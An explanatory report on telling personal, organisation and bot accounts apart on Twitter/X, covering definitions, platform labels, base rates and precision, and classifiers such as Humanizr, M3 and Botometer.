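# Detecting organisation and bot accounts on Twitter: base rates, classifiers and their errors

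## Personal, organisational and automated accounts

Twitter, founded in 2006 and renamed X in July 2023, is a social network where accounts publish short posts that anyone can read. For most of its history, outsiders could collect these posts cheaply and in bulk, and social scientists used them in many studies of elections, rumours and public opinion. Some accounts belong to private individuals, some belong to organisations such as companies, ministries and newspapers, and some post automatically. Account-type detection is the attempt to sort these accounts by software, usually with a classifier, a program that takes measurable features of an account, such as how often it posts, and returns a label or a number.

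Which accounts a researcher should count depends on the research question. Suppose a researcher wants to know what Americans think of the data centres being built near their towns, and finds three posts against them: one from a resident worried about her water bill, one from an environmental group with a press officer, and one from a bot. The bot belongs to the network described in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, an August 2026 report on 200,000 automated accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres. Only the resident is a member of the public giving an opinion. Someone studying disinformation would instead keep the bot and exclude the resident.

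Misidentifying an account's type also causes errors in other tools. Huang and Carley (2020) note in *Discover Your Social Identity from What You Tweet* that methods that guess a user's gender may not work on organisation accounts. Any gender guessed for BMW's account, for example, would be meaningless.

### Speaker and operator

An account can speak for one person or a group, and a person, software or both can operate it. These two properties vary independently, yet most labelling schemes put them in one list. Huang and Carley sorted users into seven classes, and their "government official" class included both the US Department of Labor and an individual congressman. In *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), human checkers chose between "human", "company", "bot" and four other labels. "Company" describes whom the account speaks for, while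 "human" and "bot" describe who or what operates it. The study then treated only suspended accounts and self-declared bots as automated, so it would have counted a company feed run by undeclared software as human.

It is clearer to classify accounts separately by whose they are and by how automated they are. A personal account is controlled by a single individual. An organisation account speaks for a group, company, institution or agency, whoever types the posts. A bot is an account on which software does all or most of the posting, and a cyborg is an account that a person and software run together. An account can therefore have a label of each kind, such as an organisation account that is also a bot.

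| Account | Speaker | Operator | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire feed | A news agency | Software | Organisation account and bot |
| President's official account | The office | Staff, by hand | Organisation account |
| Local party branch that cross-posts from Facebook | The branch | A volunteer writes, software sends | Organisation account; bot or cyborg |
| Celebrity with a media team | One person | Several people, often with scheduling tools | Personal account, sometimes a cyborg |
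| Hashtag retweet bot | Nobody in particular | Software | Bot |
| Paid troll | The paymaster, behind an invented person | A hand | Sockpuppet, not a bot |
| Person whose replies a chatbot writes | One person | A hand and software | Personal account and cyborg |

A newswire's account is easy to classify once we separate the question of whether an account is automated from the question of whether it belongs to a person or an organisation. The US president's official account is nearly as easy. @POTUS belongs to the office and passes from one holder to the next, whereas a politician's own account stays with the politician, even though the same staff may well write the posts on both.

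The party branch is harder to classify. A volunteer writes a notice on Facebook and a linking tool copies it to X, so a person writes the posts but software publishes them. X's *About automated account labels* describes automated accounts as ones that perform "programmed actions through the X API", the interface through which outside programs read and write posts. X's page about profile labels explains the same label as a sign of content "not produced by a human". The copied notices fit the first description but not the second, because a human wrote them. If accounts are classified by how they post, the branch is a bot when it only copies notices and a cyborg when the volunteer also logs in to answer people.

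A celebrity's account remains personal so long as the celebrity controls it, even if other people have the password. Under *Authenticity* (2025), X's policy on fake accounts and spam, social media managers may run accounts for others. Detectors can still misclassify such accounts. Huang and Carley point out that celebrities and news agencies often look like bots because they use teams and automated services and have many more followers than accounts they follow.

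A bot that retweets a hashtag has no clear speaker. *Broker Bots* (2014) gives the example of accounts that retweet every popular post about cricket, or about Boston. The maker of such an account may have no view on the topic. A researcher who reads its retweets as support counts the original authors twice.

Paid trolls are the reverse case, because a human runs the account under a false identity. Gorwa and Guilbeault, in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), propose the word "sockpuppet" for manually controlled accounts with fabricated identities. Their best-known example is the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted pro-Russian material under invented profiles. A perfect bot detector would not flag these accounts. After the 2016 US election, journalists used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, so "bot"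 in a news story does not necessarily mean an automated account.

The newest case is the person who posts with a chatbot, and X has been acting against such accounts. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that X took down tens of thousands of accounts in July 2026 in a campaign against automated replies. Since February, a program has been able to reply through the API only where the original author has mentioned or quoted the account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The rule does not cover replies that a person enters by hand, so someone who asks a chatbot for a clever answer and pastes it in has posted by hand, even though the words are not their own. This is the reverse of the party branch's case, and records of how the post reached X will not show that a chatbot wrote it.

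### Bots, social bots and cyborgs

Gorwa and Guilbeault trace how the word "bot", once used for web crawlers, chat programs and hijacked computers that send spam, came to mean automated social media accounts. They also explain a persistent confusion about security firms' claims that bots produce more than half of all web traffic. These claims refer mostly to crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact with anyone on social networks.

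In the stricter usage, a social bot is a bot that passes itself off as a person. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, define social bots as automated accounts "designed to mimic humans and influence discourse", which excludes an openly labelled earthquake alert. Many authors do not require imitation. *Broker Bots*, for example, defines a social bot as a bot that interacts with other users. Some security researchers use "socialbot", written as one word, for a hostile infiltrator with a false identity. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017), a literature survey, found no consensus on the term, and *Social Bots* (2017) found that some definitions explicitly exclude accounts that others include. Figures for "social bots" in different papers may therefore cover different kinds of account.

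The more serious disagreement is over partial automation. A cyborg is usually defined, following a 2010 paper by Chu and others, as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has fixed how much assistance it takes. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers someone who schedules tweets in TweetDeck, a widely used posting tool that Twitter bought in 2011, or the BBC, if its account posts automatically and an editor checks it occasionally. *Tweets as impact indicators* (2014), a study of accounts that share links to scientific papers, treated cyborgs as a separate class, made up of accounts that mix automated and human-written tweets.

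Most detection work classifies accounts only as human or bot, so cyborgs must be put in one class or the other. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count an account as a bot if it is "totally or partially automated". *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015) classified an account as automated if a human judge perceived any sign of automation in its tweets. By contrast, *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) lists cyborgs and managed accounts among the benign accounts that a detector can wrongly flag as malicious.

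A narrow definition of a bot, which requires full automation, would miss an operator who runs fifty accounts by script and steps in only to answer awkward questions. That person is doing what a bot operator does, and may step in precisely to avoid detection. A wide definition would include a press officer who schedules Monday's posts on Friday. The right definition depends on what the researcher is measuring. If it is the volume of posts that software sends, the press officer's scheduled posts belong in the count. If it is whether real people hold an opinion, those posts still express a person's opinion. Problems arise when a researcher uses a classifier trained on one definition but reports the results under the other.

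### What an outsider can see

Researchers can see only an account's public data, which includes its profile (name, handle, picture, description, follower counts), its posts and their timing, and the accounts it follows, mentions and reposts. The volunteers who judged accounts for *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) also looked at the number and kinds of apps each account had posted from and checked the links in its posts.

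The platform has much more evidence about its accounts than anyone working from public data. Gorwa and Guilbeault list IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints as evidence that academics lack. The gap has since widened, because X now asks the holder of a suspicious account for a selfie video, or for Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

X displays a set of account labels whose meaning has changed several times. Twitter began testing an "automated" label in September 2021 and opened it to all bot accounts in February 2022, according to Engadget's *All Twitter bot accounts can now include a label* (2022). X's *Developer Guidelines* now require every automated account that uses the API to show the label, name its operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages. Operators turn the label on themselves, though, and X's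 help page still describes it as an invitation-only test. In August 2026, X began letting businesses create a new kind of bot account with a built-in "automated by" tag that names the owner, according to Hutchinson's *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (2026).

The automation label is good evidence that an account is a bot, but its absence is only weak evidence that an account is not, because an operator who means to deceive will not switch it on. A labelled bot is not suspect in itself, since X's *Automation rules* (2026) permit automated posts from news feeds and weather data, and automated reposts if they are not spam. The rules forbid automated likes and require X's written approval for AI reply bots.

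Twitter's checkmarks describe an account's speaker, not its operator, and are less reliable than they look. Twitter introduced the blue checkmark in 2009 for accounts it judged active, notable and authentic. In late 2022 it began selling blue checkmarks by subscription, without proof of identity, and added gold ones for organisations and grey ones for governments. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 80% of 299 Americans surveyed in January 2023 misunderstood the gold and grey checkmarks. A researcher who treats "verified" as a single category across those years is combining accounts verified under incompatible criteria.

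A blue checkmark may now appear on a person's account or an organisation's. Grey covers both government bodies and individual officials, so it does not distinguish between them. Gold is the most useful for finding organisations. Malik (2025) reported in *X splits Verified Organizations into ‘Premium Business’ and ‘Premium Organizations’* that X split its scheme for organisations in October 2025 and assigned gold to the business half. Under the terms of X's *Premium Business*, X reviews each applicant and rejects personal accounts, except for some businesses built around a personal brand. The cheapest tier costs $200 a month in the United States. A local party branch is unlikely to pay that, and without a gold mark, anyone sorting accounts by checkmark would mistake it for a private person.

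### Scores, errors and base rates

Because the labels leave most accounts unsorted, researchers use classifiers. A bot classifier typically gives each account a bot score that measures how closely the account resembles the bots in the classifier's training data. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the account has an 80% chance of being a bot. It also does not measure how automated the account is, although Cresci and colleagues would like to replace yes/no labels with scores that do.

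To get a yes or no, the researcher picks a threshold and flags every account that scores above it. Each account then falls into one of four groups. A flagged bot is a true positive and a flagged non-bot a false positive. A bot that escapes the flag is a false negative, and a non-bot that the classifier rightly leaves alone is a true negative. Several measures come out of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of bots that the classifier flags. Many papers call it recall.
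- Specificity is the share of non-bots that it leaves unflagged. One minus specificity is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the true share of bots in the population under study.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one group of accounts, the bots or the non-bots. Precision mixes the two groups, and so it depends on how many of each there are. Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Bots that the classifier catches make up a share πSe of all accounts, and non-bots that it wrongly flags make up (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Precision is the caught bots divided by everything flagged:

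precision = πSe / (πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

Take an invented population of 1,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Bots (100) | Non-bots (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 |

A classifier that correctly labels 90% of bots and 90% of non-bots will be wrong about half the accounts it flags in a sample of 100 bots and 900 non-bots, because it will flag 90 of each. With equal numbers of bots and non-bots, as in many test sets, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) would be 90%. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, it would flag 9 of them and 99 non-bots, and its precision would be about 8%.

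A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by Se / (1 − Sp), which here is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The odds were 1 to 9 before the flag, so they are even after it. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would increase precision from 50% to 91%, while the same increase in sensitivity would bring it only to 52%.

Raising a classifier's threshold increases its specificity but makes it miss more bots. If a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 98%, then in a sample of 100 bots and 900 non-bots the classifier flags 60 bots and 18 non-bots, a precision of 77%, and misses 40 bots. That threshold suits someone about to accuse named accounts in print, but perhaps not someone trying to remove bots from an opinion sample. The gold checkmark works like an organisation detector with a very strict threshold, because hardly any private individuals have it and most organisations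 don't either.

Two common summary figures hide all this. The first is accuracy, the share of all accounts that the classifier labels correctly. In the invented population, a rule that calls every account human is 90% accurate but finds no bots. *MAG-Bot* (2026), a detection study, includes such a rule as a baseline, and the baseline's precision and recall on bots are both zero.

The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen non-bot. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing classifiers because it needs no threshold, but it does not depend on the base rate. It would be the same whether bots made up half of the accounts or one in a hundred, although the precision of the flags would be very different.

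All of these figures also depend on which accounts are counted as bots. If 30 of the 90 wrong flags fell on cyborgs, a definition that includes partial automation would make those 30 correct and raise precision from 50% to 67%, with no change to the classifier or its scores. Cresci and colleagues point out that an evaluator who labels cyborgs as human when testing a detector built to find partial automation inflates its false positive rate. Critics and makers of Botometer, the Indiana University classifier that social scientists have used most, disagree partly because of this mismatch in definitions.

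## How organisation accounts are recognised and how common they are

Organisation accounts are easier to identify than bots, because most people who look at a profile agree on whether a person or an organisation runs it. The usual estimate, that organisations run 9.4% of Twitter accounts, comes from *Organizations are Users Too* (McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths, 2015). Later designers have compared their own classifiers with Humanizr, the one released alongside that estimate.

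### A random sample of accounts

McCorriston and colleagues sampled Twitter accounts by picking account ID numbers at random between 10,000 and one billion. Sampling from the stream of posts would have included too many people who post a lot, and following links between accounts could have missed people with few connections. From their random sample, they kept the 34,000 accounts that had at least 100 posts and a profile description in English.

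They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label each account as personal or organisational, using much the same definitions as in the previous section. Workers saw the account's name, description, picture and six recent posts. Each batch of fifteen questions included two whose answers the researchers already knew. If a worker got either wrong, the researchers threw out the whole batch, which removed 34.3% of all responses. They kept an account only when three workers had given it the same label, which left 20,273 accounts.

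In McCorriston and colleagues' sample of 20,273 accounts, 18,362 were personal and 1,911 (9.4%) belonged to organisations. The organisations had written 5.4% of the posts, but that figure counts everything the accounts had ever posted, so it probably understates organisations' share of newly collected posts. Over each account's last 100 posts, organisations posted 0.58 times an hour and people 0.43 times. If those rates are per-account averages, organisations were writing about 12% of new posts. McCorriston and colleagues suspect that people post less as they lose interest in the site, while organisations keep posting for the sake of their reputation.

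Organisations also had far more followers, but it is unclear how many more because the paper describes the difference both as "nearly an order of magnitude" and as an audience nearly three times as large. Either way, organisations' share of what people read was well above their share of posts.

### What the 9.4% is a share of

Each step in the sampling changed which accounts could be counted, so the 9.4% organisation share applies to a specific population. The ID range limited that population to accounts opened before November 2012. This limit seems to have had little effect, since the researchers found no significant difference when they repeated the exercise with ID numbers up to three billion. But that check cannot cover accounts opened after 2015, or those on X since it began selling checkmarks.

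The 100-post minimum removed people who signed up, posted a couple of times and left, as well as the neglected accounts of small firms and village clubs. It is unclear which group lost more accounts. Most of the remaining organisations had low lifetime post totals, which suggests that many others fell just short of the cut-off. However, nobody counted the dormant personal accounts, and there may have been many.

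Requiring a profile description probably raised the organisation share, because organisations have an obvious reason to explain who they are, whereas many private people leave the field blank. The description also had to be in English, so the figure does not cover Arabic or Japanese Twitter.

Requiring a unanimous vote may have affected the estimated share of organisations most. McCorriston and colleagues report that all three workers gave the same label to 90.7% of accounts. The published percentages are consistent if the failed checks removed 34.3% of the 34,000 accounts, leaving about 22,350, and the workers agreed on 90.7% of those. On that reading, about 2,080 accounts drew a split vote, more than the number of organisations in the final sample. The organisation share would have been 8.5% if all the disputed accounts were personal and 17.9% if all were organisations. The true share is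 presumably between these, but the disputed accounts are unlikely to contain the same one-tenth share of organisations as the rest. They are more likely to be cases such as a freelance photographer who trades under a business name.

McCorriston and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.95. This seems too high. If three workers are unanimous on 90.7% of accounts, and only about one account in ten is an organisation, kappa should be between 0.70 and 0.75. That is still decent agreement, but it leaves more room for doubtful cases than 0.95 would.

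Workers also had no option to label an account a bot. An automated account that convincingly posed as a person would have received three votes for "personal", so the remaining 90.6% may include bots.

The share of organisations varies between samples. An earlier study by Yin and others found 7.8%, but it used only accounts with at least 200 posts tagged with a location. In the McGill sample, 87.9% of organisations had never tagged a location, against 78.8% of people, so Yin's method was bound to undercount organisations. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2018), in *AI for Trustworthiness!*, had crowd workers label 1,500 accounts from each of three collections of posts from 2016. Organisations were 13.1% of those discussing floods in Louisiana, 16.6% of those discussing Hurricane Matthew and 8.9% of those discussing gender-based violence. The hurricane share is plausibly higher because relief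 agencies and news outlets post about hurricanes. Anyone who needs the organisation share of a particular collection would do better to label a few hundred of its accounts than to use the 9.4%.

### Humanizr and its two versions

Humanizr is a support vector machine, a program that treats each account as a point in a space of measured features and looks for the boundary that best separates organisations from people in its training data. The features come from the account's profile and 200 of its posts. For content, the program picks the 13 items whose use differs most between organisations and people, for whole words, word stems, word endings and hashtags. Style features include the average length of words and posts, how often the account uses links and hashtags, and how quickly it introduces new words, since organisations were expected to use a narrower vocabulary. Behavioural features include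 the share of posts that are retweets or mention other users, and the ratio of the account's followers to the accounts it follows.

McCorriston and colleagues trained and tested the program on a balanced set, in which half of the accounts were organisations, and on a natural set, in which organisations were about as rare as in the sample itself. The mix matters because a support vector machine is trained to keep total errors low. If nine in ten training accounts are personal, it makes the fewest errors by labelling doubtful accounts as personal.

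The balanced version correctly labelled 89.4% of organisations and 88.2% of people. The natural version correctly labelled 98.2% of people but only 58.6% of organisations, partly because it had few organisations to train on. The researchers kept both data sets the same size, and since they had only 1,911 organisations, a balanced set could hold at most 3,822 accounts. A natural set of that size contains about 360 organisations. When they trained the natural version on all 20,273 accounts, it correctly labelled 66.0% of organisations and 98.6% of people.

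Applying the precision formula from the previous section to 1,000 accounts like those in the sample, 94 of them organisations, shows what these rates mean in practice.

| Version of Humanizr | Organisations found (of 94) | People wrongly flagged (of 906) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 107 | 44% |
| Natural, small training set | 55 | 16 | 77% |
| Natural, all the data | 62 | 13 | 83% |

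Most of the accounts that the balanced version flags as organisations are personal. It labels 88.3% of the 1,000 accounts correctly, whereas calling every account personal would be right for 90.6%. It flags 191 accounts, so using the flagged share to estimate the share of organisations would give about double the true figure.

The balanced version is still useful for removing organisations from a sample of public opinion. It leaves a sample that is about 1.2% organisations, but it also discards 12% of the people. The natural version trained on all the data discards very few people, but leaves a sample that is about 3.5% organisations. The natural version is better for studying organisations, because more than half of the accounts that the balanced version labels as organisations belong to private individuals. McCorriston and colleagues released both versions of Humanizr, so readers need to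 know which one a paper used.

The Humanizr paper reports its main result, 95.5, as an F1 score in the introduction and as accuracy in the results section. Accuracy is clearly the right name, because Humanizr correctly labels 66.0% of organisations and 98.6% of people, and weighting these rates by each group's share of the sample gives 95.5%. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity for one class, and for organisations the same rates give an F1 of only about 74%. The two names can be reconciled, since an F1 pooled over all accounts and both classes always equals accuracy when every account gets exactly one label. But 95.5 is a badly misleading measure of how well Humanizr finds organisations.

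All of these rates come from accounts on which three annotators agreed, so Humanizr probably does worse on disputed ones. Its results are stable when it has at least 100 posts per account. With fewer, the natural version misses most organisations and the balanced version becomes worse at recognising people.

### Classifiers that need less than 200 posts

Downloading 200 posts for every account was slow and expensive even when Twitter's data were easy to get, so several researchers have tried to do without them. De Silva and Riloff (2014), in *User Type Classification of Tweets with Implications for Event Recognition*, used the text of a single post, so they classified posts rather than accounts. If someone pastes a newspaper headline into a post, the program may well label that post as an organisation's and the same person's next post, a complaint about a headache, as personal. De Silva and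 Riloff regard this as an advantage because the label shows where the words came from.

One dataset contains 200,000 English posts, 10% of them from organisations. The organisation posts came from only 58 accounts listed in web directories. Posts were treated as personal if they were sent from phone or tablet apps, or if they came from accounts whose names consisted of personal names or whose descriptions began with "I'm". In a manual check of 600 accounts of each kind, 87.1% of the app users and 91.5% of those chosen by name or description were clearly individuals.

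A crude rule, which labels a post as an organisation's if it contains a link and is not a reply, found 91% of organisation posts in this material with 67% precision. A support vector machine that combined this rule with the words of the post, signs of emotion, resemblance to news headlines and the use of "I" and "you" reached 89.0% precision and 89.4% sensitivity. A Spanish version, trained with 83 organisations, did slightly worse. McCorriston and colleagues object that 58 organisations are a small and probably biased sample, which seems fair. The precision also depends on the 10% share of organisation posts that De Silva and Riloff chose.

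They also found that labelling accounts as organisations or people helps to detect events. They collected posts with words like "strike", "rally" and "riot", which have other meanings, and had workers mark the ones that mentioned real civil unrest. In English, 36.5% of the posts that their classifier attributed to organisations mentioned a real event, compared with 5.3% of those it attributed to people. They then trained a separate event detector for each type of author and sent each post to the matching one. This raised the F1 for posts about unrest from 62.0% to 70.6% in English and from 67.9% to 80.5% in Spanish. Posts about disease outbreaks showed smaller gains. Giving a single detector the author type as an input made almost no difference in English. The gain came from letting each detector learn how one type of author uses the keywords, and the author labels did not have to be perfect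 for this to work.

Wood-Doughty, Mahajan and Dredze (2018), in *Johns Hopkins or johnny-hopkins*, instead ignored what accounts post. Their classifier, an extension of a tool called Demographer, needs one post only to get the author's profile, which Twitter attached to each post it supplied. A neural network reads the account's name character by character, and the program combines the result with profile features such as the ratio of followers to followed accounts and whether the description contains "my" or "our".

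They also found an easy source of labels. Twitter users can group accounts into public lists, and about 250 lists with names suggesting "companies" or "family" yielded 28,000 organisations and 19,000 individuals. Another 161,000 individuals came from accounts that linked to a LinkedIn page. Spot checks of 100 accounts from each group found hardly any errors. But these accounts are not typical. People who link to LinkedIn tend to present themselves professionally, and accounts on other people's lists are probably more popular than most.

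To compare the two programs fairly, they ran both on the McGill accounts, 86% of which they could still retrieve in March 2018. With organisations at their natural proportion, Humanizr was right about 94.8% of accounts and their network about 94.6%, a difference well within chance. Labelling every account a person would have scored 89.5%, so both programs removed about half of the errors. On a balanced test Humanizr did clearly better, 89.6% to 85.8%. The 200 posts therefore contain extra information about organisations, but it hardly affects overall accuracy when organisations are rare.

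Wood-Doughty and colleagues assume that a bot detector has already removed the bots. They cite the high agreement among the McGill workers as a sign that few accounts are neither personal nor organisational, but this argument is weak because the workers had only two answers to choose from.

The most widely applicable of these programs is M3, from Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*. It uses an account's name, handle, description and profile picture to estimate age, gender and whether the account belongs to an organisation, and it works in 32 languages. Training began with about 60,000 organisation accounts from 676 Twitter lists. The image half of the program then labelled accounts from a pool of 37 million unlabelled profiles, and the labels it gave with at least 90% confidence became training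 examples for the text half. The researchers also translated descriptions word by word into other languages. The final training set for the organisation task had nearly 24 million examples, almost all of them labelled by the program itself.

On the 18,587 McGill accounts that still existed in October 2018, M3 found 80.7% of organisations and correctly classified 98.6% of people. At a 9.4% base rate of organisations, that gives a precision of about 86%, higher than any version of Humanizr. Wang and colleagues overstate M3's lead somewhat by comparing it with Humanizr trained on a small dataset, which found 58.6% of organisations. Humanizr found 66.0% when trained on all the data, which narrows the gap from 22 percentage points to 15. In the same comparison, Demographer found 64.4% of organisations and correctly classified 97.3% of people, for a precision of about 71%.

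Translation and self-labelling improved M3's results outside English. Without them, its F1 score for recognising organisations, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.898 to 0.660 on 4,732 accounts in 32 languages. The profile picture alone did almost as well as the full program, scoring 0.892, presumably because a logo looks much the same in any language.

The M3 test results call for caution for two reasons. The crowd workers who labelled the multilingual accounts had to put every account that wasn't a person's under "organization/bot", so a high score on that test does not show that M3 can tell a company from an automated account. The researchers also put nine personal accounts for each organisation in their mostly English test set, an assumption based on McCorriston and colleagues' finding that organisations made up about 10% of English-language accounts opened before late 2012.

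### Telling people, organisations and bots apart

In *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, Tavares and Faisal (2013) tried to distinguish people, corporations and bots using only the times at which they posted. They chose 100 accounts each of people, large corporations and known bots. Personal accounts posted more as the day went on, peaking at nine in the evening. Corporate accounts posted mostly during office hours, with a dip at noon, while many bots posted either at a steady rate or in a burst at one or two fixed hours.

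The classifier learns, for each type, how likely a post is at each hour and after each length of silence, and assigns an account to the type that makes its posting times most probable. It classified 75.8% of accounts correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. With bots left out, it separated people from corporations 84.6% of the time. If its error rate were the same for both types, its precision would be only about 36% at a 9.4% base rate. I also expect it to do worse on small organisations than on corporations, since a volunteer who runs a tenants' association's account probably posts in the evening, as people do from personal accounts.

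Daouadi, Zghal Rebaï and Amous (2019), in *Organization, Bot, or Human*, report much better results using 15 features of an account's profile, including the account's age, number of posts and whether it has a description. Their program found 91.9% of organisations with a precision of 88.8%, and did better on people and bots. They report F1 scores of 96% or more for all three types after adding synthetic examples of the rarer ones.

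The organisations came from the McGill data set, while the people and bots came from another group's. The McGill sampling admitted only accounts with a description, at least 100 posts and a creation date before November 2012. Those conditions correspond to three of the program's 15 features, so it could have partly learned to recognise which data set an account came from. Bots also made up an unrealistic 59% of the accounts. From the per-class results, I estimate that precision for organisations would drop to between 61% and 81% in a population that was 9.4% organisations and otherwise human. Daouadi and colleagues also tested the program on 1,983 accounts they had labelled themselves, and it did very well, but the organisations in that test were Fortune 500 companies, which are among the easiest organisations to recognise.

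A three-way scheme also allows only one label for an account that belongs to an organisation and is also a bot, such as the newswire feed in the previous section.

Employees' accounts are hard to classify for a different reason. Pandey and colleagues created a separate class for people whose profiles mention an organisation they work for or founded, and it held between 7% and 9% of the accounts in each collection. This report treats these as personal accounts, but a Red Cross information officer who posts during a flood is not quite an ordinary member of the public. *My Views Do Not Reflect Those of My Employer* (Palosaari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared organisations' official accounts with those of their members in Twitter discussions of climate change. The two groups differed substantially in how active they were and in whom they retweeted, so merging them, or studying only the official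 accounts, can give a skewed picture of an organisation.

The results from Pandey and colleagues' own classifier show why a summary score can't be trusted on its own. They report an F1 of up to 92%, pooled over all classes, and an accuracy of 72% to 77%, but these two measures should be identical, as noted above. For the posts on gender-based violence, putting every account in the largest class would have given 76.1% accuracy, and the classifier reached 77% at best. When they ran it on all 1.7 million accounts in the hurricane collection, it labelled 0.83% of them as organisations, whereas crowd workers had found 16.6% in their sample. If that sample was close to random, the classifier missed nearly all of the organisations.

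### Newer work

Nobody appears to have published a new estimate of the organisation share for X as a whole in 2025 or 2026. The closest figure comes from *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026), which covers a single conversation. A keyword search of names and profile descriptions marked 844 of 8,148 users, or 10.4%, as media accounts. This is close to 9.4% but measures something different, because the keywords also match individual journalists and the search does not cover companies, charities or ministries.

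Researchers still use older methods to sort accounts. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses M3 to identify organisations among Twitter accounts that post about scientific papers, and finds that organisations tend to describe the findings more faithfully than other accounts do. For *The Role of Organizations in Networked Mobilization* (2025), a study of the 2011 student protests in Chile, two people sorted the accounts by hand and checked student groups' websites when in doubt. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.85. Hand-sorting is slow, but it let the researchers give the leaders of student groups their own category, whereas Pandey and colleagues' scheme would put a group's president in the same class as its other staff.

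Researchers can now use a general-purpose language model to recognise organisation accounts. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) used Meta's LLaMA-3-70B to sort Twitter accounts into companies, organisations, groups, people and others, based only on the username and description. The researchers then checked the 217 accounts in the "organization" and "other" categories by hand and removed 112, so the model's labels were evidently not good enough to use unchecked.

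The most recent example, *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (de Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia, 2026), classified about 766,000 Instagram accounts that had posted advertising. A standard language-processing library, spaCy, first guessed from each account's name whether it was a person, an organisation, a product or something else. It did poorly on many of the most popular accounts, whose handles often mix a brand with a personal name, so the researchers also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look at names and handles, and let its answer override spaCy's. Accounts in the class that combines organisations with places and with national, religious and political groups wrote 45% of the posts, against 53% for people. The 45% is far above the 5.4% on Twitter, as one would expect of advertising. The accuracy of the split is hard to judge because the paper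 gives no error rates for the labels.

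## How bot classifiers work

Like Humanizr, bot classifiers turn an account into a list of numbers and compare it with labelled accounts. Botometer is the best example because its developers at Indiana University have published descriptions of its main versions and many social scientists have used it. *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial by Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, reports that the tool handled about a quarter of a million queries a day. The live version has since lost its supply of data, so the steps below describe how it worked until 2023.

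### One account, step by step

When a user entered an account's handle, Botometer collected the account's profile, its 200 latest posts and recent posts by others that mentioned it. In the first section's example, a volunteer for a local party branch writes notices on Facebook and a linking tool copies them to X. A small branch like this gets few mentions, so some of Botometer's later measurements would be based on very little data.

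The program then calculated more than 1,000 features. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150. There are so many because one measurement can produce many features. For example, the program worked out the frequency and proportion of nine parts of speech in each post. It then summarised each of these 18 measurements across all the posts with eight statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the entropy (a measure of how varied the values are), which gave 144 features.

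The features fall into six classes. The reasons given here for why a feature matters are plausible explanations and not part of the method.

Profile features include the number of digits in the handle, whether the account still has the default picture, and the account's age. Someone who registers 500 accounts by script may let the script generate handles full of digits, and probably won't find a picture for each account. Such accounts also tend to be young, because the platform removes many of them before they get old. A party branch with a logo and a ten-year-old account looks human on these features.

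The "friends" class of features describes the accounts that the account being classified retweets or mentions, and those that retweet or mention it. Botometer measured how old these accounts were, how many languages they used and what share had default profiles. If most of the accounts that retweet someone were created in the same month and have no profile picture, they may well belong to one operator.

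For the network features, the program mapped who retweets whom, who mentions whom and which hashtags appear together. It then measured each map's density, the share of possible links that exist, and its clustering, how often an account's contacts are also linked to each other. Clustering tends to be higher for people, whose contacts often know one another, than for accounts that reply to strangers. A spammer who adds the same five trending hashtags to every post produces a very dense hashtag map.

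Temporal features include posting rates and the time between consecutive posts and between consecutive retweets. Software on a timer posts at regular intervals, while people post in bursts and stop to sleep. These features would not reveal the automation in the branch's account, because the linking tool publishes whenever the volunteer writes.

The content features would probably make the branch look more like a bot. They include the number of words in each post, the variety of those words and the use of adjectives. Notices of monthly meetings, like posts made from a template, have similar lengths and repeat the same words. Advertising bots use a lot of adjectives.

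Sentiment features score the words in tweets for happiness and arousal (emotional intensity), and count emoticons. A bot that repeats one message about a candidate keeps the same tone for weeks, while a person's mood varies. A party branch is also consistently positive about its own candidate. The content and sentiment features rely on English, so Botometer also returned a score without them for accounts in other languages.

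All these numbers went into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the handle has more than four digits, and each answer leads to another question or a final label. During training, a program picks the question that splits the labelled accounts into the purest groups. It can measure a group's impurity as the chance that two accounts drawn at random from it have different labels. That chance is 0.5 in a group that is half bots. If a question splits the group into halves, one 90% bots and the other 10%, the chance falls to 0.18 in each.

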